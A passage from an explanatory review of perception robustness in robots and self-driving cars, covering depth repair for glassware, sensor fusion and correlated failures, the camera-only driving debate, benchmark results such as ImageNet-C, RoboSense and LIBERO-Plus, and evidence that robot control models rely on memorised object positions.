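MIR-Depth uses the camera's depth readings as evidence but can depart from them. It first estimates depth roughly from the colour image, the raw depth, an outline of the object and the output of Depth Anything V2, a network that infers relative depth from a single picture. For each pixel, it then scores candidate depths in three ranges. One covers the whole workspace, in case the camera measured the wall behind the glass, and two narrower ones around the first estimate help with details such as a thin rim. It moves the estimate towards the best-fitting candidates over eight rounds.

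On TransCG, this method reduces the average error to 6.8 mm and corrects 90% of the readings that were off by more than 20 mm. But it was trained on other TransCG images. Fu and colleagues then tested it, without retraining, on four datasets not used in its training, along with two earlier methods trained on TransCG.

| Dataset (average error in mm) | DFNet | ReMake | MIR-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
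| TransCG (training dataset) | 12.6 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| TODD | 69.5 | 37.2 | 32.9 |
| HouseCat6D | 45.0 | 40.2 | 36.4 |
| TRansPose | 116.5 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| ClearPose | 127.7 | 309.1 | 122.3 |

The averaging differs slightly between TransCG and the rest, but not enough to explain errors five to eighteen times as large. With an error of 7 mm, a gripper will usually close around a drinking glass, but with an error of 33 mm it may close in front of the glass or push it over. On ClearPose, the newest method barely beats DFNet, the oldest of the three. ReMake, which came second on TransCG, is far worse than both.

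Better depth data helps robots pick things up. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *HDCNet* that their repair method raised grasp success on transparent and reflective objects by 60% in the best case. Fu and colleagues show that MIR-Depth leads to more sensible grasp positions for household glassware, but they give no success rate. They also describe a case that no repair method can solve from a single image. The edges of a perfectly clear object against a plain background may be almost invisible, and even a person could not tell its shape. The robot would have to move the camera and take another image.

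### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, and engineers can do this at three stages. In early fusion, they join the raw readings, for example by attaching a lidar distance to each camera pixel. In feature-level fusion, a network first converts each sensor's data into a grid of learned features, often laid out as a map seen from above, and later layers merge the grids. In late fusion, a separate detector for each sensor produces a list of objects, and a final program merges the lists.

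Late fusion is the easiest to build and debug, and it keeps working if one detector stops reporting. However, it discards weak evidence. If each detector reports only objects that score above 50%, late fusion misses a pedestrian who scores 40% in both the camera and the lidar. Early and feature-level fusion can combine such weak evidence, but only if the readings come from the same place and moment. If the recorded angle between camera and lidar is off by half a degree, points at 50 metres land 44 cm to the side, enough to assign a pedestrian the distance of the building behind. If a car moves at 30 metres per second and its two sensors record 50 milliseconds apart, the readings disagree by 1.5 metres. Moving a sensor can also make a trained detector less accurate, and Kong and colleagues devoted one of their contests to lidar detectors that must handle new sensor positions without retraining.

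When a sensor drops out, a feature-level network may receive a grid of zeros. If its training data included no such grids, its output may be unreliable even though the other sensors still work. Developers can reduce this risk by blanking out sensors at random during training. RAF takes another approach and weights each sensor by how reliable it currently seems. Training on useless images can also hurt performance. DinoRADE suggests that K-Radar's many blocked frames are one reason earlier systems gained so little from adding a camera to radar.

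A sensor that gives a wrong reading with a small expected error is harder to handle than one that has stopped working. A common way to combine two distance estimates is to weight each by the inverse square of its expected error. Suppose a glass is 0.80 metres away, and the kitchen robot's depth camera again sees through it and measures 1.00 metre, with an expected error of 5 mm. A second method uses the glass's outline and correctly gives 0.80 metres, with an expected error of 20 mm. The depth camera gets 16 times the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.99 metres. That is 19 cm too far, yet its expected error is just under 5 mm, slightly smaller than the camera's alone.

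The two readings differ by nearly ten times their combined expected error, so a simple check would reveal the conflict but not which reading to discard. The robot needs information about the situation to decide that, such as that the object is glass. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a driving benchmark for bad weather, notes that researchers have barely studied how such contradictions between sensors affect later reasoning and decisions.

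### Why a second sensor helps less than it seems

If two sensors each miss 1% of hazards and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.01% of cases. This hundredfold improvement over a single sensor depends almost entirely on the misses being independent. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as dense fog, and the rest are independent. The shared cause makes both sensors miss in 0.1% of cases, and the remaining misses, 0.9% for each sensor, coincide in another 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for fully independent misses.

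A third sensor hardly changes how often all the sensors miss if the same cause affects it too. Three independent sensors would all miss in 0.0001% of cases, but with the shared cause they all miss in slightly more than 0.1%, almost the same as with two.

Sensors that share no parts can still fail together, because the same weather can affect them all. For example, if fog is present 4% of the time and two sensors each miss 20% of hazards in fog and about 0.2% otherwise, each misses about 1% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same hazard in 0.16% of cases, nearly all of them in fog. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives 0.01%, which underestimates the risk by a factor of 16.

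K-Radar contains real examples of a shared cause. RAF sorts K-Radar's 58 sequences by the state of the camera image and finds 21 clean, 28 partly blocked and 9 in which no objects are visible. It notes that the weather may have degraded the lidar and radar in those nine as well. This is evidence that shared causes exist, but it doesn't show how many misses they account for. Sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a dirty bumper, and the same recognition software may fail on all their data at once.

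A less accurate sensor can therefore be the better one to pair with a camera. If the camera misses 1% of cases and a radar misses 5%, for unrelated reasons, both miss in 0.05% of cases. That is less than half the rate for the two more accurate sensors that share a tenth of their misses.

Adding a second sensor can also increase false alarms. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses few obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. If each sensor has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate is almost 2%. Braking only when both sensors agree cuts the rate to 0.01%, but the car then misses almost 2% of real obstacles if each sensor alone misses 1%.

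### The dispute over camera-only driving

*特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), a Chinese commentary that sides with Waymo, reports that Waymo's sixth-generation car carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while a Tesla relies on eight cameras.

Tesla argues that cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough for driving because, as Musk wrote in 2021 in a remark quoted by Contrary Research, "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets." Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in January 2026 that "the cameras have enough information already" and that the difficulty lies in extracting it, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim*. In the transcript of the talk, *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), he estimates that 30 seconds of driving supply about two billion units of input, which the network has to convert into steering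 and braking. Learning which details matter takes many examples of rare events. Tesla's customers can supply them, since by his estimate their cars do 500 years' worth of driving every day.

This makes the low price of cameras a safety argument for using them. Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate that all the sensors on a Tesla cost $400. Cheap sensors let a company sell millions of cars, which encounter unusual situations that a small fleet with better sensors may never record.

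Musk also argues that extra sensors do harm. In August 2025, he asked "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. According to Futurism, he said that this ambiguity raises the risk and that Tesla turned off its radars to increase safety. The problem is real, because a radar with poor vertical resolution receives much the same echo from a road bridge as from a truck stopped beneath it, and a car that brakes for every such echo will sometimes brake hard when the road is clear. But removing the radar also removes a check on the camera, including when glare has made the camera's reading wrong.

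In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, concedes the point about human eyes, calling cameras alone a very reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. He objects to relying on them in cars that should be much safer than people. With weak sensing, he says, the safety curve "flattens out way too early", so more data and better software bring less and less improvement. Lidar and radar emit their own signal, so they work in darkness and when the car faces a low sun. Outsiders cannot check where the curve flattens without Waymo's internal comparisons, but the photon arithmetic supports the general idea, because training cannot restore a saturated pixel.

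The failures on public roads support both sides. Tesla's crashes in glare and dust fit Dolgov's argument, although Tesla attributes at least part of the glare problem to processing. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar but still drove into closed construction zones, which fits Elluswamy's view that the hard part is understanding the scene. A camera-only car that cannot see can also slow down or stay parked. Tesla uses this option in Austin, where its service now closes an hour earlier than it did when it launched in June 2025. Lidar would at least help cars avoid pets, and Lambert thinks it would solve the problem. A lidar with resolution as fine as the one Ikeda and colleagues used would place about a dozen points on a kitten 40 metres away, by day or night, but the software would still have to recognise those points as something to avoid.

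Safety records do not isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the company's mileage as proof that cameras are not enough. But Waymo's cars used lidar and radar on those miles, so the record can show that the combination works, not that each part is necessary. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's detailed maps and its choice of where to operate could each account for part of that difference. Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, considers Waymo's data promising but narrow.

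Tesla's figures have a different weakness, which is that drivers supervise the system. Elluswamy says that Tesla's cars travel at least twice as far between collisions with Full Self-Driving as with manual driving, both on and off highways, but this measures the cameras and a human together. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blog critical of the company, counts 950 crashes with deployed airbags in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year before, and argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that the Cybercab, which has no supervising driver, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Without the mileage and the causes of the crashes, that count is weak evidence about the cameras.

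Tesla's removal of radar is the closest thing to an experiment, because it changed the sensors on cars that were otherwise the same. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* cites Washington Post interviews with former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, who said that crashes, near misses and other mistakes increased afterwards. Their accounts don't provide a measured rate, and the software that replaced the radar may have been immature in 2021. Waymo could run a cleaner comparison on its own recordings by training one model on all the sensors and another on the cameras alone.

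## Why trained vision systems misread unfamiliar scenes

Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs that, as far as the recall files show, nothing had hidden from their sensors. A trained network can misread a scene that the sensors capture clearly, because its programmers don't specify what a closed ramp looks like. Instead, training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its average error on labelled examples is low. The network can therefore learn any rule that lowers this error, even one that holds only in the training data.

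### Four ways to misread a clear scene

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Lidar detectors can learn one from the position of the sensor. If every training car carries its lidar at the same height, the points from other cars' bonnets always lie about the same distance below it. The network can use that distance to identify cars and learn little about their shape. The cue then fails when the lidar is mounted on a taller vehicle. One team in the RoboSense Challenge, a competition described by Kong and colleagues, calls this a "geometric shortcut". Another team found that the standard detector's mean average precision, which rises towards 100 as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, was 87.9 with the lidar in fixed positions and 63.0 when the positions varied. New blind spots probably explain part of the drop.

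Rare cases have little influence on training. If an event makes up 0.03% of the examples and the network gets every one wrong, its average error rises by only 0.03 percentage points. The 0.03% comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual events. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The remaining 2,000 or so miles are split among many kinds of event, such as furniture on the road, flocks of birds and a falling scooter. The filter also relied on labels from existing perception software, so it may have missed some of the hazards that such software fails to recognise.

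Some driving conditions are rare in datasets but common on the road. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 unusual driving scenes and uses an older dataset, nuScenes, to help decide what counts as unusual. Night driving counts because 88% of the nuScenes scenes took place by day. More night recordings would fix that gap, but events such as falling scooters are so rare that no practical amount of driving would capture thousands of them.

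Other objects fit none of the detector's labels. A detector that knows only cars, pedestrians and bicycles must label a sofa on the motorway as one of the three or treat it as background, and training it on more pictures of cars will not help. Mohan adds an explicit "unknown" category and tests it on kinds of object that never appear in the training images. Some earlier tests were easier because their training images could contain the "unknown" objects, unlabelled.

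The detector may also be very confident that the sofa is a car. A typical classifier gives each category i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the sofa scores 4 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 0 for bicycle, the probability of "car" is 87%. This means only that "car" fits better than the other two options, since the probabilities must add up to 100% and "none of these" is not on the list. Training can also raise confidence without changing the answer. If an actual car scores 2, 1 and 0 for the same classes, the network is already right, with 67% confidence. Doubling the scores raises that to 87% and lowers the training loss.

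A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 87% of the cases where it reports 87% confidence. A model can be well calibrated on its test set but not in a new city. Mohan warns that overconfident errors lead to bad plans, because the planner gets no sign that they may be wrong.

### What ImageNet showed, and what later models changed

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the leading test of image recognition in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced its test images. They took new photographs from the same website and a similar period, had crowd workers check them under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 for a new test set. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original ones. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%,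 a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Years of tuning might have fitted the models to the old test images. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others. Across the models, in per cent,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking barely changed. Chance could account for only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidates. The drop came from a difference in selection that they had tried hard to avoid.

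*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that adds blur, noise, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. Networks had become much more accurate between AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015), but their relative robustness had hardly changed. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

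Models trained on billions of web images have since done much better on ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so these models have already seen such damage in training. They designed six stranger distortions and tested how well models sorted the distorted images into 16 broad categories. One large web-trained model recognised 99.8% of the undamaged images, but only 45.2% of those rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures and 24.6% of those partly covered by stickers.

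The distortions are hard for people too. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead. This is progress, but choosing among 16 possible answers for a still photograph is much easier than finding a pedestrian in time to brake.

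### The RoboSense contests

The five RoboSense contests test similar weaknesses on tasks closer to a robot's work. The scores below run from 0 to 100 but measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Baseline | Winner | Main idea of the winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about driving scenes | 43.5 | 61.0 | Training on a larger model's answers and on damaged images; several models vote |
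| Move through simulated buildings with people in them | 62.5 | 70.2 | Reusing successful runs in training |
| Detect objects with lidars in new positions | 60.5 | 78.4 | Describing local shape instead of absolute position |
| Find the aerial image that matches a description | 37.3 | 49.8 | Separate modules for satellite, drone and ground images |
| Detect objects from a four-legged robot after training on labelled car data | 35–47 | 58.5 | Pretraining on six lidar datasets; levelling the ground in every scan |

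(The baseline in the last row is a range because the figures that Kong and colleagues give for it disagree.)

The winning lidar entry counters the geometric shortcut by replacing the coordinates of each small group of points with a summary of how the points spread around their centre. Raising the sensor by 30 centimetres changes every point's coordinates but not the spread of a given set of points. Distant objects return too few points for this to work well, so the team used an ordinary detector beyond 30 metres.

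Higher scores in this contest do not always mean that a system copes better with a moved sensor. The third-placed team merged several successive lidar scans into a denser one, which raised its score from 60.5 to 72.9. Adding training data from several lidar positions then raised it only to 74.3. Most of the gain came from denser data, which would probably help a lidar in any position. The second-placed team reported gains in both conditions, from 87.9 to 90.4 with the lidar in fixed positions and from 63.0 to 74.6 in varied ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 24.9 points to 15.8.

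The winner of the driving contest had uneven gains. In the final phase, it answered every question about image corruption correctly, but its score on multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene fell to 53.1%, from 92.5% in the first phase. The untuned baseline scored 78.6% on those questions. A team that chose its model on the first-phase results would have had no warning of the drop.

On the four-legged robot, the winning detector found more cars than the baseline, but it may not have located them more precisely. Both scored 25.4 when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by 70%, though the baseline figure may not be reliable.

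### RoboStressBench

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests general vision-language models on roughly 7,200 questions about scenes that are hard to see or interpret. The difficulty comes from materials (a transparent cup), viewpoint (an object cut off by the edge of the image), lighting or geometry (a pile of objects), which are divided into 16 subtypes. Models choose an answer from a list or mark an object's location.

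The best of 16 models, a version of Qwen3.5, scored 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, though their developers have since released stronger models. The test limited every answer to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have disadvantaged models that reason at length.

These averages don't show how much the difficult conditions matter, because some questions would be hard in any scene. Wu and colleagues therefore edited some ordinary images to add a difficult condition and asked the same questions before and after the edit.

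| Model family | Original image | Edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

Qwen3.6 scored highest in both conditions, but its score also fell the most. The last two families got almost everything wrong from the start, so the small change in their scores doesn't show robustness. Flaws in the editing may explain some of the losses.

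Larger models did better overall but had the same weaknesses. The largest Qwen3-VL model beat the smallest by 12.7 points on the whole test, yet it scored only 25.2% on stacked objects. No model scored above 28.3% on stacked objects, which a robot must handle to unload a dishwasher.

### Corruption tests of 3D detectors

A 3D detector draws a box in space around each object. To test its robustness, researchers usually take clean driving recordings and corrupt them with simulated bad conditions. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) is typical. Its simulated fog alters the camera images and deletes more lidar points at greater distances, its snow adds false points, and its night darkens only the images. Because the scene stays the same, any drop in performance comes from the corruption alone. Real recordings from snowy and clear days show different scenes, so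 comparing them can't isolate the effect of the weather. But deleting points imitates fog only crudely, because real fog can also reflect the laser, so that the lidar records a point in the fog instead of on the car behind it.

*MambaFusion* (2026) presents a camera-lidar detector that scores 68.5 mAP across 20 types of damage, 4.6 points more than an earlier system, RoboFusion. But the two lose almost the same share of their clean-data scores, 8.55% and 8.58%, so the gain is mostly in general accuracy, as it was between AlexNet and ResNet. The new detector is 1.7 points better than RoboFusion in simulated rain and 1.9 points worse in simulated snow.

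Damage to the lidar usually hurts performance more than damage to the cameras. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found this in every model it tested, which suggests that these detectors rely on the lidar for most of their geometry. A combined system with a damaged sensor can perform worse than one good sensor alone. Mohan reports that strong systems for labeling every lidar point score 5 to 16 points lower when a sensor fails or its recorded position drifts. A method that estimates how much to trust the camera lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, while a strong competing method lost about 5.

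Scores from different papers are hard to compare because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) explains, the papers differ in how they create the damage, how severe it is, which version of a model they test and how they score it. A detector that loses 8% in one paper may be less robust than one that loses 15% in another.

### Altered road signs

People can also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose, for example by altering a road sign so that a network misses or misreads it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that such signs consistently fooled one commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published methods for hiding signs on four popular vehicle models. Two of the 30 combinations of method, sign and vehicle worked reliably and the other 28 had no effect, an overall success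 rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. These attacks can therefore work on commercial cars, but they transfer poorly from one system to another. A likely reason for the low success rate is that the cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed throughout the approach, while one that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. As a result, success rates measured on single images overstate the threat from hidden signs and can understate the threat from false ones.

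### Varied and synthetic training data

The most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of scene. One RoboSense team had to adapt a detector from cars to drones and four-legged robots, which sway as they move. During training, the team randomly tilted the car's lidar scans along with their labelled boxes, and the detector's score for detecting cars rose by 14.5 points. This required no new recordings or labels.

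Training on damaged data works in much the same way. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests lidar detectors on six types of damage. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset, its training method raised the scores of all six combinations of detector and object type, in one case from 62.2 to 67.1 out of 100. On a second dataset, it raised five of six. The sixth, pedestrian detection with one detector, fell from 4.2 to 3.9, but that detector was already useless for finding pedestrians.

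Such gains may not extend to damage that the training left out. Li and colleagues cite earlier work finding that several ways of altering training images improved ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled those in the test. In their own experiment, training on the six new distortions raised the web-trained model's accuracy on the stickered images from 24.6% to 67.4%, and lowered its accuracy on undamaged ones by just 0.6 points. They ran the experiment to check that the task was solvable, and they advise against using such training to make models robust, because the next distortion will be different.

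Developers can also generate training data for rare events. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with video from a single forward-facing camera, such as a dashcam. It estimates the car's path, and a video generator creates matching views for five more cameras, so the clip can be used to train a driving policy that requires six views. In simulated tests on rare events, the original policy crashed in 58.8% of runs. Additional training on 10,000 ordinary clips cut this to 11.1%, and adding generated rare events cut it to zero.

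Most of that improvement came from the ordinary clips. The percentages also fit a test of only about 18 scenarios, in which 11.1% means two crashes. Generated views and real multi-camera recordings of the rare events both brought the crash rate to zero, which shows that generated views can be useful for training. But the rate rose to 5.6%, or one crash, when Liu and colleagues added a second source of rare events, and the test is far too small to show that the problem of rare events is solved. The generator also guesses the side and rear views, so it may leave out a cyclist who was beside the real car.

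### Large pretrained models and open vocabularies

Developers can start from a network already trained on a huge, varied set of images instead of collecting examples for every situation. They usually keep most of the network fixed and train a small added part on their own labelled data. *DINOv3* (2025) presents such a network, trained without human labels. It beats its predecessor by 10 points on artistic renditions of objects, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. It also scores highest on ImageNet-C among the models compared, though the findings in *LAION-C* make that result weaker evidence of robustness to anything new.

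Much less training data exists for lidar than for images. Mohan describes an adapter that lets a fixed image network process lidar data. With few labels, it beat the best earlier methods for transferring knowledge from images by 3.0 and 5.2 points on two benchmarks.

Open-vocabulary detection replaces the fixed list of categories with text, so developers can add a category by typing it. One network turns a phrase such as "sofa" into a list of numbers, another does the same for each region of the image, and the detector reports regions whose numbers are close to the phrase's. Wu and colleagues used such a detector, Grounding DINO, to propose labels for their benchmark, but people had to check the proposals and remove bad ones. A robot at work has nobody to do this. Someone also has to think of the word, so a car that searches for "sofa" and "ladder" may still overlook a fallen scooter. A working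 "unknown" category would at least mark the scooter as an obstacle.

### Adaptation during use

The ImageNet-C benchmark tests a network on each damaged image separately, but a robot in fog sees thousands of foggy images in a row. Researchers quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argue that such tests underestimate robustness in many applications. A network could, for example, adjust its internal brightness and contrast statistics to the current weather without any labels. This helps only if the condition lasts, so it would do little for a car that drives into a cloud of smoke.

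In self-training, the detector labels recordings from the new setting, trains on the labels it is most confident about, and repeats the process. This added another 11 points for the RoboSense team that tilted its scans. The team did it before the final test, with recordings from the new robots, so the result does not show that a robot can safely retrain itself while it works.

Self-training also depends on the detector's confidence values, which are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes. If the detector labels a sofa as a car with 87% confidence, a threshold of 70% turns the mistake into a training label, and the next version will repeat it with higher confidence. Another team reduced this risk by having a second network check the labels, although two networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

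A robot can repair the image instead of changing the network. Wu and colleagues had a model identify the main difficulty in an image, such as darkness, and an image editor correct it before the model answered. This raised a small Qwen3-VL model's score from 43.2% to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.7% that the next larger version scored without any repair. Editing each image takes time and can change details. If the editor redraws the rim of a glass in the wrong place, the robot will reach for the wrong spot.

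## How robot control models use and misuse camera images

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Testers usually judge a VLA by whether the robot completes the task, but a model can sometimes pass that test without using its cameras to find the target object.

### From images to movements

A typical VLA for a robot arm receives an image from a fixed camera that overlooks the table (the scene camera), often a second image from a camera on the wrist, an instruction, and readings of the arm's position. A pretrained vision-language network converts image patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers and combines them. The last part of the model turns the result into an action chunk, a short series of movements that the arm carries out before the model processes new images. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust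 Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. This version outputs ten steps of seven numbers each, with three numbers for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper.

Some VLAs pick each movement from a fixed list of values, much as a language model picks the next word. π0.5 uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement step by step. In training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε:

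x = tε + (1 − t)a.

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives the mixture, the images, the instruction and the arm's position, and learns to predict ε − a, the noise minus the demonstrated movement. To control the robot, it starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference. Suppose the right movement is 2 cm to the left and the random starting value is −1 cm. The difference is −3 cm, so subtracting a tenth of it ten times changes the value from −1 cm to 2 cm.

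In this procedure, the network learns to copy the demonstrated movement from whatever cues predict it, without having to locate the glass. Its inputs also omit the scene camera's position, and training with the camera in one place does not teach the network to adjust when the camera is moved.

A world-action model (WAM) also learns to predict how the scene will change. *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents one such model, argues that this gives the model more to learn from, because a demonstration supplies a single action for each moment but a whole video of what followed, including contact and moving objects. However, most of the next frame looks like the current one, so a network can predict video well by copying the background. ΔWAM therefore predicts only the difference between the current and future frames. It also penalises errors more heavily in the parts of the prediction that depend on the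 robot's movement. To find those parts, its developers fed eight slightly altered versions of each demonstrated movement into a separate video model and compared the futures it predicted.

WAMs differ in whether they predict video while controlling the robot. LingBot-VA alternates between predicting frames and choosing actions, whereas FastWAM predicts video only during training.

### High scores from remembered positions

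LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023, is a standard test for both kinds of model. Its 40 tasks fall into four groups: Spatial varies the objects' positions, Object varies which object the robot must pick up, Goal varies what the robot must do in a fixed scene, and Long contains tasks with several stages. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained policy on about 50 demonstrations per task, then test it on the same 40 tasks.

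Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* that tests with repeated layouts and few instruction templates reward shortcuts. If a tin of soup is always in roughly the same place, a network that has learned to reach there scores as well as one that finds the tin in the camera image.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, looked for this shortcut in OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that scores 97.1% on LIBERO. Deleting the instruction barely changed its success on the Object tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry out the original task. Policies failed nearly every time when all the images were black, so they did depend on the images. These results fit a policy that uses the image mainly to recognise the scene and then repeats the movements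 it learned there.

The LIBERO-Plus benchmark contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, covering seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. The table shows success rates for five early models under four of these kinds of change.

| Policy | Unchanged LIBERO | Moved camera | New starting pose | Lighting | Background |
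|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 76.8% | 93.6% |

New lighting changes the colours in an image but leaves each object at the same pixels. Moving the camera changes which pixel corresponds to which place on the table. If the robot starts in a different pose, a memorized series of movements ends in the wrong place.

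Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. The camera may move 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away, while other variants turn it by only 2 to 10 degrees. The camera score therefore averages over both small changes, like a knocked bracket, and large ones, like a complete reinstallation.

The wrist camera explains much of OpenVLA-OFT's lead over the version without one. LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, so the wrist images stay much as they were in training. A robot whose wrist camera is also moved would probably do worse than 56.4%.

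Fei and colleagues also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected several of the policies, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target sharply lowered success. When they tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, success was consistently lower than it would be if the two effects were independent. Independent effects multiply, so if a moved camera alone preserves 60% of a policy's usual success and noise alone preserves 80%, the two together would preserve 48%.

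### What happens when the images are wrong

While LIBERO-Plus mostly changes the scene before the robot starts, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) interferes with the images as the robot works. It tested three VLAs and three WAMs, all trained on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, in about 196,000 simulated runs. Some tests covered the target object, the gripper or the points of contact in the images. Others removed one camera's view, or made one camera supply old images while the other stayed current.

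| Model | Normal images | Target covered | Gripper or contact covered | One view missing | One view out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (VLA) | 97.0% | 91.3% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 24.0% |
| π0 (VLA) | 92.5% | 81.0% | 71.6% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 97.2% | 93.4% | 47.5% | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| FastWAM (WAM) | 98.8% | 93.4% | 69.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 97.0% | 84.7% | 70.4% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
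| LaWAM (WAM) | 98.5% | 93.4% | 69.1% | 18.0% | 16.6% |

A robot that picks up an object it cannot see may be relying on memory of where the object was in the training scenes, in which case it will fail as soon as someone puts the object elsewhere. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore treats high scores with a covered target as something to investigate rather than as evidence of robustness. The scores alone don't show whether the robot is relying on memory, because they are averages that include runs where the target was only partly covered or was covered for only part of the run. A patch over the object may also reveal its position.

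A second experiment provides much stronger evidence. The testers moved the target and put a different object in its usual place, with both in full view. No model succeeded in more than about 22% of runs, and OpenVLA-OFT and FastWAM succeeded in less than 5%. The grippers touched the wrong object far more often than in the other tests. Adding objects that resembled the target in category, colour, shape or use did much less harm, and every model still averaged above 80% success. The models could therefore usually tell the target from a lookalike, as long as the target was where it had been in training.

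The policies also failed more often when the scene required different movements. Success fell to between 52% and 68% when a container that had been open in training was closed and the robot had to open it first, and to between 25% and 30% when the object lay in a new pose. Success stayed much higher when the testers only made the objects' state hard to see. Changes to the target's shape also had a limited effect.

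The policies still need their cameras, as their performance collapses when a view is missing or outdated. A plausible explanation is that they have memorized roughly where to go and use current images to guide the hand there. This would also explain why covering the gripper reduced performance more than covering the target. Five of the six models depended more on the wrist camera, while the sixth, LaWAM, relied more on the scene camera.

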